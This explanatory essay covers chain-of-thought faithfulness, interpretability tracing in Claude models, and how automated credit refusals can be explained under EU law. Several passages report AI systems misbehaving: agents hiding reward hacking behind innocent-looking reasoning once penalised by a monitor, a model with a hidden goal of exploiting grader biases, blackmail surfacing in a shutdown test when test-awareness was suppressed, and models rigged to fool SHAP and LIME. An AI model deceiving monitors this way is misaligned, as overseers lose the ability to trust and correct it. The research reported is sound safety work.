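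Developers can also watch a model over many runs, while a person who receives a decision usually has only one explanation. If a model reveals a particular kind of cheating in 25% of its runs, independently each time, a monitor that reads ten such runs has a

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

chance of seeing it at least once. The same 25% would be useless to a customer who wanted to know why the model had rejected her application. Repeated sampling, as in Zaman and Srivastava's test, is therefore a better measure of monitorability than of explanation.

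The two goals differ even when a hint has no effect. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67–76% of cases, and that many didn't mention the cue. An explanation of the answer can leave out a cue that didn't affect it, but a security team would still want to know that someone had tried to mislead the model.

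Using a monitor's verdict in training can also make the monitor less effective. According to Barez and colleagues, Baker and others at OpenAI found that chains of thought exposed cheating by AI agents during training. But when the researchers included the monitor's verdict in the reward, the models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and cheat anyway. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor.

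### What a stated reason can support

A stated reason is a useful guess about what caused an answer, and people can check it. If a model writes that it rejected a job applicant for lack of experience, an employer can add five years of experience to the application and run the model several more times to allow for chance. The employer can also change the applicant's name, even if the reasoning didn't mention it. These checks work even if the written reasoning is inaccurate, but they cover only the factors that someone thinks to change.

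A factor may have influenced a model's answer even if the written reasoning doesn't mention it. In Young's tests, the reasoning didn't acknowledge the hint in about 30% of the cases where a hint led a model to switch its answer, even though the hints were plainly visible. Subtler influences, such as a bias in the training data, may be harder for a model to report and for researchers to look for.

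An argument can also be good evidence for an answer even if it isn't how the model reached that answer. A doctor can check a diagnosis against the textbook reasons a model offers, even if the model got it by matching the patient to a similar case in its training data. A reader who can verify each step of a proof doesn't need to know how the model found it. Checking the argument doesn't work for decisions that rest on judgement, because a model can usually write a plausible case for more than one outcome.

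### Has training for faithful reasoning worked?

Training in long reasoning has made models mention hints more often. In a study by Chua and Evans that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1, which had this training, mentioned them 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which did not. But this kind of training rewards correct answers, not honest explanations, and its benefits seem limited. Young reports that in Anthropic's 2025 study, faithfulness improved only modestly with more of this training, then levelled off. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

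Attempts to train models directly for faithfulness have had partial success. Tanneru and colleagues penalised inconsistencies between a model's reasoning and its behaviour, but on complex problems the models often went back to giving plausible explanations that were not the real reasons for their answers. Verbalization fine-tuning trains models to mention when they are exploiting a flaw in their reward. Zaman and Srivastava point out that the tests of this method closely resemble its training examples, so the method may not work in other situations.

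A better test would use influences that were absent from the model's training. In one such test, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trains a model on ordinary mathematics problems without hints, then adds wrong hints to new problems and counts how often the answers change. Its models have 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, so even a good result might not apply to the largest systems.

Another approach is to train models to ignore hints. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose rewarding a model for behaving consistently across related prompts, such as giving the same answer whatever opinion the user expresses. They argue for the method but do not show that it produces faithful reasoning. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with users.

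Some newer models rely on hints less. A LessWrong post, *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on …*, quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4 used them "substantially less frequently" than earlier models. This makes the model's answers more dependable, but it gives researchers fewer cases to study in which a hint changed the answer. If hints change a model's answer only 10 times and it mentions the hint in 3 of those cases, the true rate at which it mentions them could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

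A high score on the hint test would not prove that the problem is solved either, because a model that reported a hint in every question would score 100%. Mehta's models came close to doing that when he told them to look for hints. A fair test of training therefore also needs questions without hints, so that false reports count against the model.

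## 36 + 59: tracing a calculation inside a language model

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, its explanation was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced the calculation through the network, they found a different method (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). One pathway estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the two together gave 95.

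The hint experiments can reveal an incomplete explanation only when researchers plant the cause themselves. Tracing starts from the network's internal computation, so it can sometimes reveal causes nobody thought to look for.

### Two pathways to 95

The pathways consist of features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 6. In the rough pathway, a feature for adding something near 57 activates one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. That second feature activates one for sums near 92. In the other pathway, features for the final digits 6 and 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates one for sums ending in 5.

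Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to pick the right one. An estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so the answer is 95. An estimate of 89 would have wrongly given 85. This account is simplified, because the pathways raise and lower the scores of many possible answers at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, also describes a third pathway of intermediate precision.

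The features for pairs of digits work like a memorised addition table. The network needs them because of a limit on what it can calculate in one step. A feature becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. For the problem a + b, that sum has the form

f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b),

where u(a) is the contribution of the first number and v(b) that of the second. Suppose a single feature is supposed to detect sums of 5, so it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Whatever u and v are,

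f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

If both terms on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which adds to 5. The network avoids this by first detecting particular combinations of numbers and then activating the same sum feature for every combination that gives 5.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic exercises, such as in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36), and the model used the feature to predict that year. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

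Lindsey and colleagues also traced the conversation in which the model gave its textbook explanation, and found that the same features had produced the 95. They think the explanation differs from the calculation because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through the adjustments that made its answers more accurate. A model can learn either skill without access to the other.

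### Why the neurons are hard to read

Most neurons, the units of a language model's network, respond to many unrelated things, which makes tracing much harder than if each neuron stood for one idea. A likely reason for these mixed responses is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them.

Suppose a network has only two neurons, whose outputs can be positive or negative, and must represent three features: French text, a number ending in 6, and a city in Texas. It can give each feature its own pair of outputs, which correspond to three directions 120 degrees apart:

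- French text: (1, 0)
- Number ending in 6: (−0.5, 0.87)
- City in Texas: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer tests for a feature by multiplying each of the two outputs by the matching number in that feature's pair and adding the results. French text produces the outputs (1, 0), which give a reading of 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the other features. If the later layer treats negative readings as zero, it detects only French.

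Features interfere with each other when they occur together. French text containing a number that ends in 6 produces (0.5, 0.87), which gives readings of about 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half strength. If all three features are present, the outputs cancel to (0, 0) and the network detects none of them. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, and most of the ideas a language model represents are absent from any given sentence.

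A researcher looking only at the first neuron would see it respond to all three features, and couldn't tell whether an output of −0.5 meant a number ending in 6 or a city in Texas. A real model has far more neurons and features, and nobody knows the directions in advance.

### Building a more readable copy

Ameisen and colleagues deal with this by training a second network to imitate part of the first. In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens (words or parts of words), and a block of neurons called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token. The second network, a cross-layer transcoder, replaces the MLPs with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had up to 30 million features, with about 235 active per token on average.

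Training minimises the quantity

L = Σ‖ŷ − y‖² + λS,

where y is the output of an original MLP, ŷ is the transcoder's imitation, and S is a penalty that grows roughly with the number of active features. The constant λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. Without the penalty, the transcoder could reproduce the original activity in a form that is just as tangled. In the two-neuron example, it would ideally discover the three directions by itself, because one active feature is the cheapest way to reproduce each of the common patterns.

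People then have to label the features, usually by reading passages in which a feature is strongly active and looking for what they have in common. Addition allows a more thorough check, because the researchers could run all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and plot when each feature was active. The plots showed that they had mislabelled several features when they relied on text alone. For example, they had thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 was for any sum ending in 5. Similar mistakes must be harder to notice with features for vaguer ideas, such as different reasons for refusing a request.

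The next step is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which on one particular prompt. If a source feature has activity a and its connection to a target has weight w, it contributes

A = a × w

to the target's input. A source with activity 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6, and the target's total input is the sum of all such contributions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software removes those with little effect on the answer. This typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. What remains can still include hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group related features by hand.

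### Checking the graph by changing the model

The graph describes the copy, which may reach the same answer in a different way from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested the graph on the original. They reversed the activity of groups of features, which goes further than switching them off, and looked at how the other features and the answer changed.

Reversing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit pathway but left the rough estimate mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, as if the final digits were 9 and 9. The same test on the final 9 gave 91, although final digits of 6 and 6 would have given 92, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Reversing the rough features for either number disrupted the estimate but not the last-digit pathway.

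The answer 98 alone doesn't rule out carrying, since 9 + 9 also carries a 1 and the tens digit would still be 9. Better evidence against carrying is that each pathway kept working when the other was disrupted, whereas in the schoolbook method the tens depend on the result for the ones. The model's description is therefore wrong as an account of the main calculation, though the graph is incomplete and could have missed a small contribution from something like carrying.

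Other cases give cleaner results. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. The graph also contained a shortcut leading more directly from Dallas to Austin. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models reason, reports that such shortcuts are common. In one study it covers, performance fell by nearly a factor of three on questions where a model couldn't use a shortcut.

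### What the traces leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are successes, and even those cover a small fraction of what the model was doing. A practised person can often spot the main mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, but testing that understanding takes more time. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, analysing 1,000 prompts would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours and leave about 750 without a good explanation.

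Some of the failures occur because the copy doesn't fully reproduce the model's activity. The researchers add the missing activity back as "error nodes", which keep the copy's output correct on that prompt but have no interpretation. In one test, a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Claude refused, but the graph for the scrambled words consisted of nearly all error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

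Attention causes a different problem, because the method records which information attention moved but not why. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed that the model answered B because a feature had marked B as correct. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, which is what a person would want explained.

The features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no feature active for all of them. Larger transcoders tended to make this problem worse. Grouping features by hand helps on a single prompt, but it takes work and makes it hard to tell whether the model uses the same mechanism on two prompts.

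Finally, the copy predicts the effects of a change reasonably well one layer later but much less well after many layers. A graph may therefore get the broad steps right and the details wrong.

### Reading the words a model is ready to say

Anthropic released its tracing tools in May 2025. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have worked together to replicate and extend the method. Gurnee and colleagues took a simpler approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Their tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that a model's internal state makes it more likely to say, immediately or later.

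At each layer, a model's state at a given word is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers calculated how a small change in each number would affect the final layer, both at that word and at later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. The model has a fixed rule for turning its final layer into a score for each word in its vocabulary. Combining this rule with the averaged effects gives each word w a direction v_w, and w gets a high score when the product v_w · h is large. Averaging picks out what a state generally disposes the model to say, rather than just its effect in one sentence.

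Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides a simple example. Its prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the strengths of "spider" and "ant". If these are s and a, the new state is

h′ = h + (s − a)(v_ant − v_spider),

which leaves everything else in h unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

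Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, swaps of this kind produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5. The direction for "ant" might already contain some of the answer 6, so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number.

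The directions the lens identifies account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activity, but they strongly affect this kind of reasoning. In another test, with 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues found the hidden concept by a separate method and split its representation in two. Swapping the part the lens can read changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the much larger remainder did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers kept the change from spreading to the readable part.

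Much of what a model does doesn't depend on these words. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

This may explain the false account of 36 + 59, since a model may be able to report some intermediate results but not the more automatic processing that produces them. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and then 49 in successively later layers. The lens might not show how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21, because a feature such as "the sum is near 92" doesn't correspond to a single word. Gurnee and colleagues also found that swaps worked poorly for number words, either because the model handles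 small numbers differently or because the lens represents them badly. They did not repeat the 36 + 59 experiment, so this explanation is a guess.

The researchers also removed the ten most active words at each point, except any that the model was about to output. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude then interacted normally but "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". The detailed results are more mixed. At the strongest setting, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice exams hardly changed. Performance on mathematics word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. This agrees with evidence from the hint experiments that written steps can affect the answer.

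The paper compares the readable words to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, which holds that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. Anthropic invited comments from two of the theory's developers, Dehaene and Naccache, who say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the paper changed partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings don't settle the question.

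### Simpler probes and automated analysis

Researchers who already know what they are looking for can often use a linear probe. This is a single weighted sum of a model's activity,

s = w · h + b,

with w and b trained on labelled examples to detect one property, such as whether a request is harmful. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes of this kind detected harmful requests better than sparse features did, especially on types of request that were not in the training data. The team then gave research on such features a lower priority. A probe can use all of the model's activity, including the part that a sparse copy fails to reproduce, which may explain some of its advantage.

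DeepMind's result concerns detection, and provides less evidence about how useful sparse features are for discovering something unexpected. Lindsey and colleagues agree that simpler tools can test an existing idea, but they expect coming up with the right idea to be harder. They were surprised, for example, by a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting its graders' biases. They expected features related to those biases to be active when the biases were relevant, but found them active in every conversation with a user.

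Researchers have tried to automate some of this labour. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started with labels written by a language model, but they generally found human labels more reliable, and no automatic method grouped the features well enough. By 2026 Gurnee and colleagues were trying out the Jacobian lens in an auditing system run by AI agents. The lens produces a ranked list of words, which suits an agent much better than a graph with thousands of connections.

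Automation is also promising because a computer can check part of the work. An agent could label a feature, predict how the answer will change when the feature is reversed, and then run the test. But a correct prediction wouldn't prove the label right. Whether the agent labelled the feature "6 plus 9" or "any sum ending in 5", it would predict that disrupting the feature will change the last digit of its answer to 36 + 59. It could only distinguish the two labels by testing other problems, such as 37 + 58. Faster labelling also wouldn't resolve the error nodes or supply the missing account of attention.

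### How much of the mechanism do people need?

Some researchers want to reverse-engineer models as fully as possible, while others would settle for tools that answer particular questions. The main argument for a full account is safety, because someone who understood every important mechanism in a model could say with some confidence that it had no hidden harmful goal. Current tracing is far from providing that understanding. Lindsey and colleagues caution that if their method found nothing wrong, this would be only very modest evidence that a model was safe.

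A negative result from a weak test changes the odds very little, as with the research agents' small experiments. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden harmful goal. If the method detects 25% of such goals, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 7.7%. If it detects 95% of them, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.6%.

DeepMind's team has since argued for a more pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose a concrete problem, try the simplest method first and judge it by results on a measurable task. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' audits, Sonnet 4.5 learned in a test scenario that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the scenario. When the researchers suppressed these and related words, it attempted blackmail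 in 13 runs, or 7%. The model's awareness of being tested had therefore hidden some bad behaviour, which the researchers discovered without fully explaining how it made the decision. The lens misses concepts that don't correspond to single words, so an audit that found nothing would still be weak evidence of safety.

A full account may also be too large for anyone to understand. Lindsey and colleagues' most consistent finding was that the mechanisms were very complex, even for simple prompts. Pan and colleagues report that no unified theory yet explains how models reason in several steps. More than one description can fit the same calculation. Some researchers describe addition in language models as working like a clock, with numbers as positions on circles. On a circle for the last digit, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding them gives 540 degrees, which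 is one full turn plus 180, the position of 5. Ameisen and colleagues think their features show essentially the same method, divided up differently.

The two sides disagree mostly about priorities. Lindsey and colleagues call the simpler methods complementary and describe their own as a stepping stone that researchers will probably replace. Gurnee, who worked on both 2025 papers, went on to develop the much simpler lens. A developer can already use a partial tool to get a useful answer about whether a model recognises that it is being tested, but would need something much closer to a full account to rule out every harmful goal, including ones nobody has thought of.

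## A refused phone contract: explaining an automated decision to the person it affects

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her not creditworthy. She asked why, and her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. In February 2025 the court set out in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* what a company must tell someone in her position. The common technical methods of explaining a decision provide only part of what she needs.

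### What the court required

Dun & Bradstreet Austria assessed the customer, whom the judgment calls CK. It gave her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The Vienna court that later heard the case saw clear signs that this information was wrong. The information showed that CK had very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

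The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the decision. The company went to court, arguing that the logic was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. But the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that CK already knew enough, even though the company had told her nothing more. When CK challenged this, the Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value given to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also provide a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its account.

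The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the law requires. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that seriously affects them. The right applied even though Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied the score and the phone operator had refused the contract. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice had held that a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox explains in *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

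The court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard. A statistician could recalculate CK's score from a formula with 40 weighted terms, but most customers couldn't tell from it whether their income or their address had made the difference. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The court reasoned that people can't fully use their GDPR right to contest automated decisions like this one without understanding the reasons for them.

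A short explanation is easier to understand than a formula but harder to check, and CK had apparently received one that was false. The court said Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the result it reported to her and the result of the actual assessment. CK has a separate right to see the data about her and check that they are correct.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests involved and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the EU's Court of Justice found that incompatible with the GDPR. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), CK's own dispute is for the national court to decide.

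### Dividing a refusal between income and address

Neither the judgment nor the press release specifies a technical method for explaining a decision. One of the most widely used is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players in a game. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. In SHAP, the players are the facts about an applicant, and the payoff is the change in the model's output.

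Suppose a model gives a typical applicant a 0.60 probability of approval. If that applicant had CK's income but kept the typical address, the probability would be 0.50. With CK's address and the typical income, it would be 0.55. With both, it is 0.20. The method adds the two facts in each possible order and averages their effects:

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of address |
|---|---:|---:|
| Income first | 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 | 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 |
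| Address first | 0.20 − 0.55 = −0.35 | 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05 |
| Average | −0.225 | −0.175 |

The two averages add up to −0.40, which is the whole fall from 0.60 to 0.20. In general, the Shapley value of fact i among n facts is

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders, S is the set of facts that come before i in a given order, and v is the model's output when it has those facts about the applicant and typical values for the rest. With 20 facts there are more than a million different sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses a shortcut for a particular kind of model.

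CK's income appears to lower the probability by 22.5 percentage points and her address by 17.5. Alone, however, income lowers it by only 10 points and address by 5, while the combination lowers it by another 25. The Shapley calculation splits this interaction equally, adding 12.5 points to each effect. The explanation therefore omits the most important thing about the decision, that the model heavily penalises low income *in that district*.

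The numbers also describe only the model, so they don't show that living in that district makes anyone less likely to pay a phone bill. The address may stand in for something the model doesn't record, such as job security or ethnic origin.

The choice of a typical applicant matters just as much. If the company compares CK with a typical applicant from her own district, the starting probability is 0.55. Income then receives −0.35, which lowers the probability to 0.20, and address receives 0 because both applicants live in the same district. If the company instead compares her with someone who has her income but a typical address, income receives 0 and address −0.30. The model and the applicant are the same in all three calculations. A company that wanted to avoid questions about its use of addresses could compare her with a typical applicant from her own district and report a correctly calculated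 address contribution of zero.

### What would have changed the result

CK can't tell from her Shapley values what she would need to change, because they are the same whatever probability the company requires for approval. If it requires at least 0.50, either the typical income or the typical address would have been enough. At 0.52, only the typical income would have been enough on its own, and at 0.58 she would have needed both.

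A counterfactual explanation answers this question directly. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the approach for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A program searches for an altered applicant x′ who is as similar as possible to the real applicant x but passes:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ c,

where d measures the size of the change, f is the model's output and c is the cut-off. Suppose CK earns €1,700 a month, the typical income is €2,400, and her probability of approval rises evenly from 0.20 to 0.55 between the two. Each extra €100 then adds 0.05, so she would reach 0.50 at €2,300. The company could tell her: "With an income of €2,300, you would have been accepted."

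This explanation is close to one the Court of Justice suggested the Vienna court could accept, which would show how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The sentence is short, and CK can act on it. If she does earn €2,300, she knows at once that the company has the wrong figure.

A counterfactual explanation can also mislead by omission. With a cut-off of 0.50, a different address would have been enough too, but the explanation about income leaves this out. Which change counts as smallest depends on how the program compares €600 of income with a move across town, and the two have no natural common scale. A fairer explanation would give several alternatives, including some based on facts CK can't easily change, because she may have most reason to contest those. Nor does a counterfactual guarantee her a contract later, since the company may have a new model or a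 higher cut-off by the time she earns €2,300.

### Explanations that disagree, and people who trust them

The example can also show why explanation methods often contradict each other. One method might start from the typical applicant and add one of CK's facts at a time. Her income lowers the probability by 0.10 and her address by 0.05, so income matters twice as much. Another might start from CK and replace one fact at a time with the typical value. That raises her probability by 0.35 for income and 0.30 for address, so the two are almost equally important. Both calculations are correct, but they measure the effect of each fact from different starting points.

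In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six popular explanation methods on several kinds of data. The methods often disagreed about which facts mattered most, and sometimes about whether a fact helped or hurt. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had encountered such disagreements in their own work. When the team showed practitioners conflicting explanations of the same prediction, most relied on a favourite method or didn't know how to choose.

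A company can also deliberately manipulate these explanations. SHAP and a similar tool called LIME test a model on many artificial applicants, some of whom have combinations of facts that no real person would have. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that detected these artificial cases. The models discriminated by race on realistic data but not on the artificial data, so the explanations often failed to reveal the discrimination. An authority checking a company's explanation therefore needs access to the model and its real decisions.

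Even an accurate explanation may not help people notice a mistake. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

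In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations did reduce blind trust when the task was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. This suggests that an explanation is most useful when it points to something a person can verify. CK can check her recorded income in a minute but has no way to check a Shapley value of −0.225. The participants in these experiments, however, were deciding whether to follow an AI's advice. A customer who has just been refused has a much stronger motive to look for errors and has more information about her own circumstances than the model has, so explanations may work better for her.

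### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks companies should use a model that needs no separate explanation. She argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that an explanation of a complicated model must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, it misdescribes the decision for the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell which group she is in.

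A readable model for the phone contract could be a table of points. An applicant starts with 60, loses 10 for an income below a certain level, loses 5 for living in certain districts, and loses another 25 if both apply. CK would get 20, as before. She could see the interaction that the Shapley values did not show, and a judge could ask why the company deducts 25 points for it.

One of Rudin's main examples is COMPAS, a commercial system with a secret formula that some US courts have used to assess whether a defendant will reoffend. Her group produced a model with three rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences. It predicted rearrest in data from a Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS did. The secrecy therefore brought no extra accuracy there, though both systems may still be too unfair or inaccurate for a court to use.

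The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate, which can hurt applicants too. If a simpler model is half a percentage point less accurate, a company with 100,000 applicants makes 500 more mistakes. How often a simple model has to be less accurate depends mainly on the type of data.

Credit records are tables with clearly defined columns, and readable models do well on these. In a 2018 competition run by FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score, entrants had to predict repayment from about 10,000 records of home-equity credit and explain the results. Rudin's team submitted a readable model that was about as accurate as the black boxes it had tried. Broader evidence is less favourable to her position. Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues (2022) found that methods combining many decision trees beat neural networks on typical medium-sized tables. A lender may therefore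 not need a neural network, but a model made of hundreds of trees is not readable either. In 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables, outperformed the tree methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. The best model for a table may still be one that nobody can read, although its advantage over a good readable model could be very small for any particular lender.

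Neural networks have a large advantage with images, sound and free text, where a single input such as one pixel means almost nothing alone. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a neural network recognised photographs with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best rival. Rudin's group has built image models that explain a decision by showing similar parts of known examples, such as a bird's striped wing, with only a small loss of accuracy. But a neural network still determines what counts as similar, so these models are only partly readable.

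Readability also doesn't guarantee that people will catch errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Those who could see a simple formula with two factors were better at predicting the model's estimates. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing when its estimate for an unusual apartment was badly wrong, perhaps because the numbers distracted them. The better argument for readable models in a case like CK's is that an expert, a regulator or a court can examine the actual rule, and the company can't give her a different one.

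### When a language model decides

A lender could give a language model CK's application letter and bank statements and ask it whether to approve her. A scoring formula has a fixed list of inputs, so a company that uses one can at least say which facts went into the decision. A language model's answer might depend on anything in the documents, including her spelling, the order of her sentences or what her name suggests about her origins. It may also depend on associations from the model's training data that aren't in her file, such as a district's reputation.

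This makes the earlier methods harder to apply. A 500-word letter has 2⁵⁰⁰ possible combinations of words, about 3 followed by 150 zeros, so a Shapley calculation has to group the words or use a tiny sample of the combinations. A sentence also has no obvious typical value. Deleting the sentence about income may not have the same effect as stating a typical income, because the model may be more likely to refuse an applicant whose income is missing.

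Counterfactual tests still work. The company can change €1,700 to €2,300 and run the model again, but it needs many runs of each version because the model's answers vary by chance. If 100 runs of each version give 50 approvals for one and 60 for the other, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The company can turn off most of this randomness, but small changes in wording may still alter the answers.

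The model can also write a fluent reason for the refusal, but as the hint experiments showed, that reason may leave out what decided the case. Sending it to CK could therefore repeat Dun & Bradstreet's apparent mistake of describing a process other than the one that produced the result. The company cannot rely on internal tracing either, because it still fails to explain most answers. Under the court's ruling, the company cannot use the difficulty of explaining the model as a defence.

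A safer design would use the language model only to extract facts, such as monthly income, from the documents, and leave the decision to a readable formula. The model could still misread a bank statement, but CK could see the extracted figure and correct it.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. Under Article 86 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used an AI system of the system's role in a decision about them and the decision's main elements. The right applies if the system is listed as high-risk in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights.

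The list covers credit assessments, except for systems that detect fraud, according to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) wrote for the Austrian government. It also covers recruitment, school admissions and access to public benefits. Wendehorst and Dorffner think Article 86 reaches somewhat further than the GDPR, because it can apply even when a person makes the final decision, if the AI's output is likely to influence that decision substantially. An applicant could then demand an explanation even if a loan officer had approved the model's recommendation. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a fully automated refusal like CK's would probably still fall under the GDPR.

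Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. But the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amended timetable, which Holistic AI reproduces in *Article 113*, contains no exception for Article 86.

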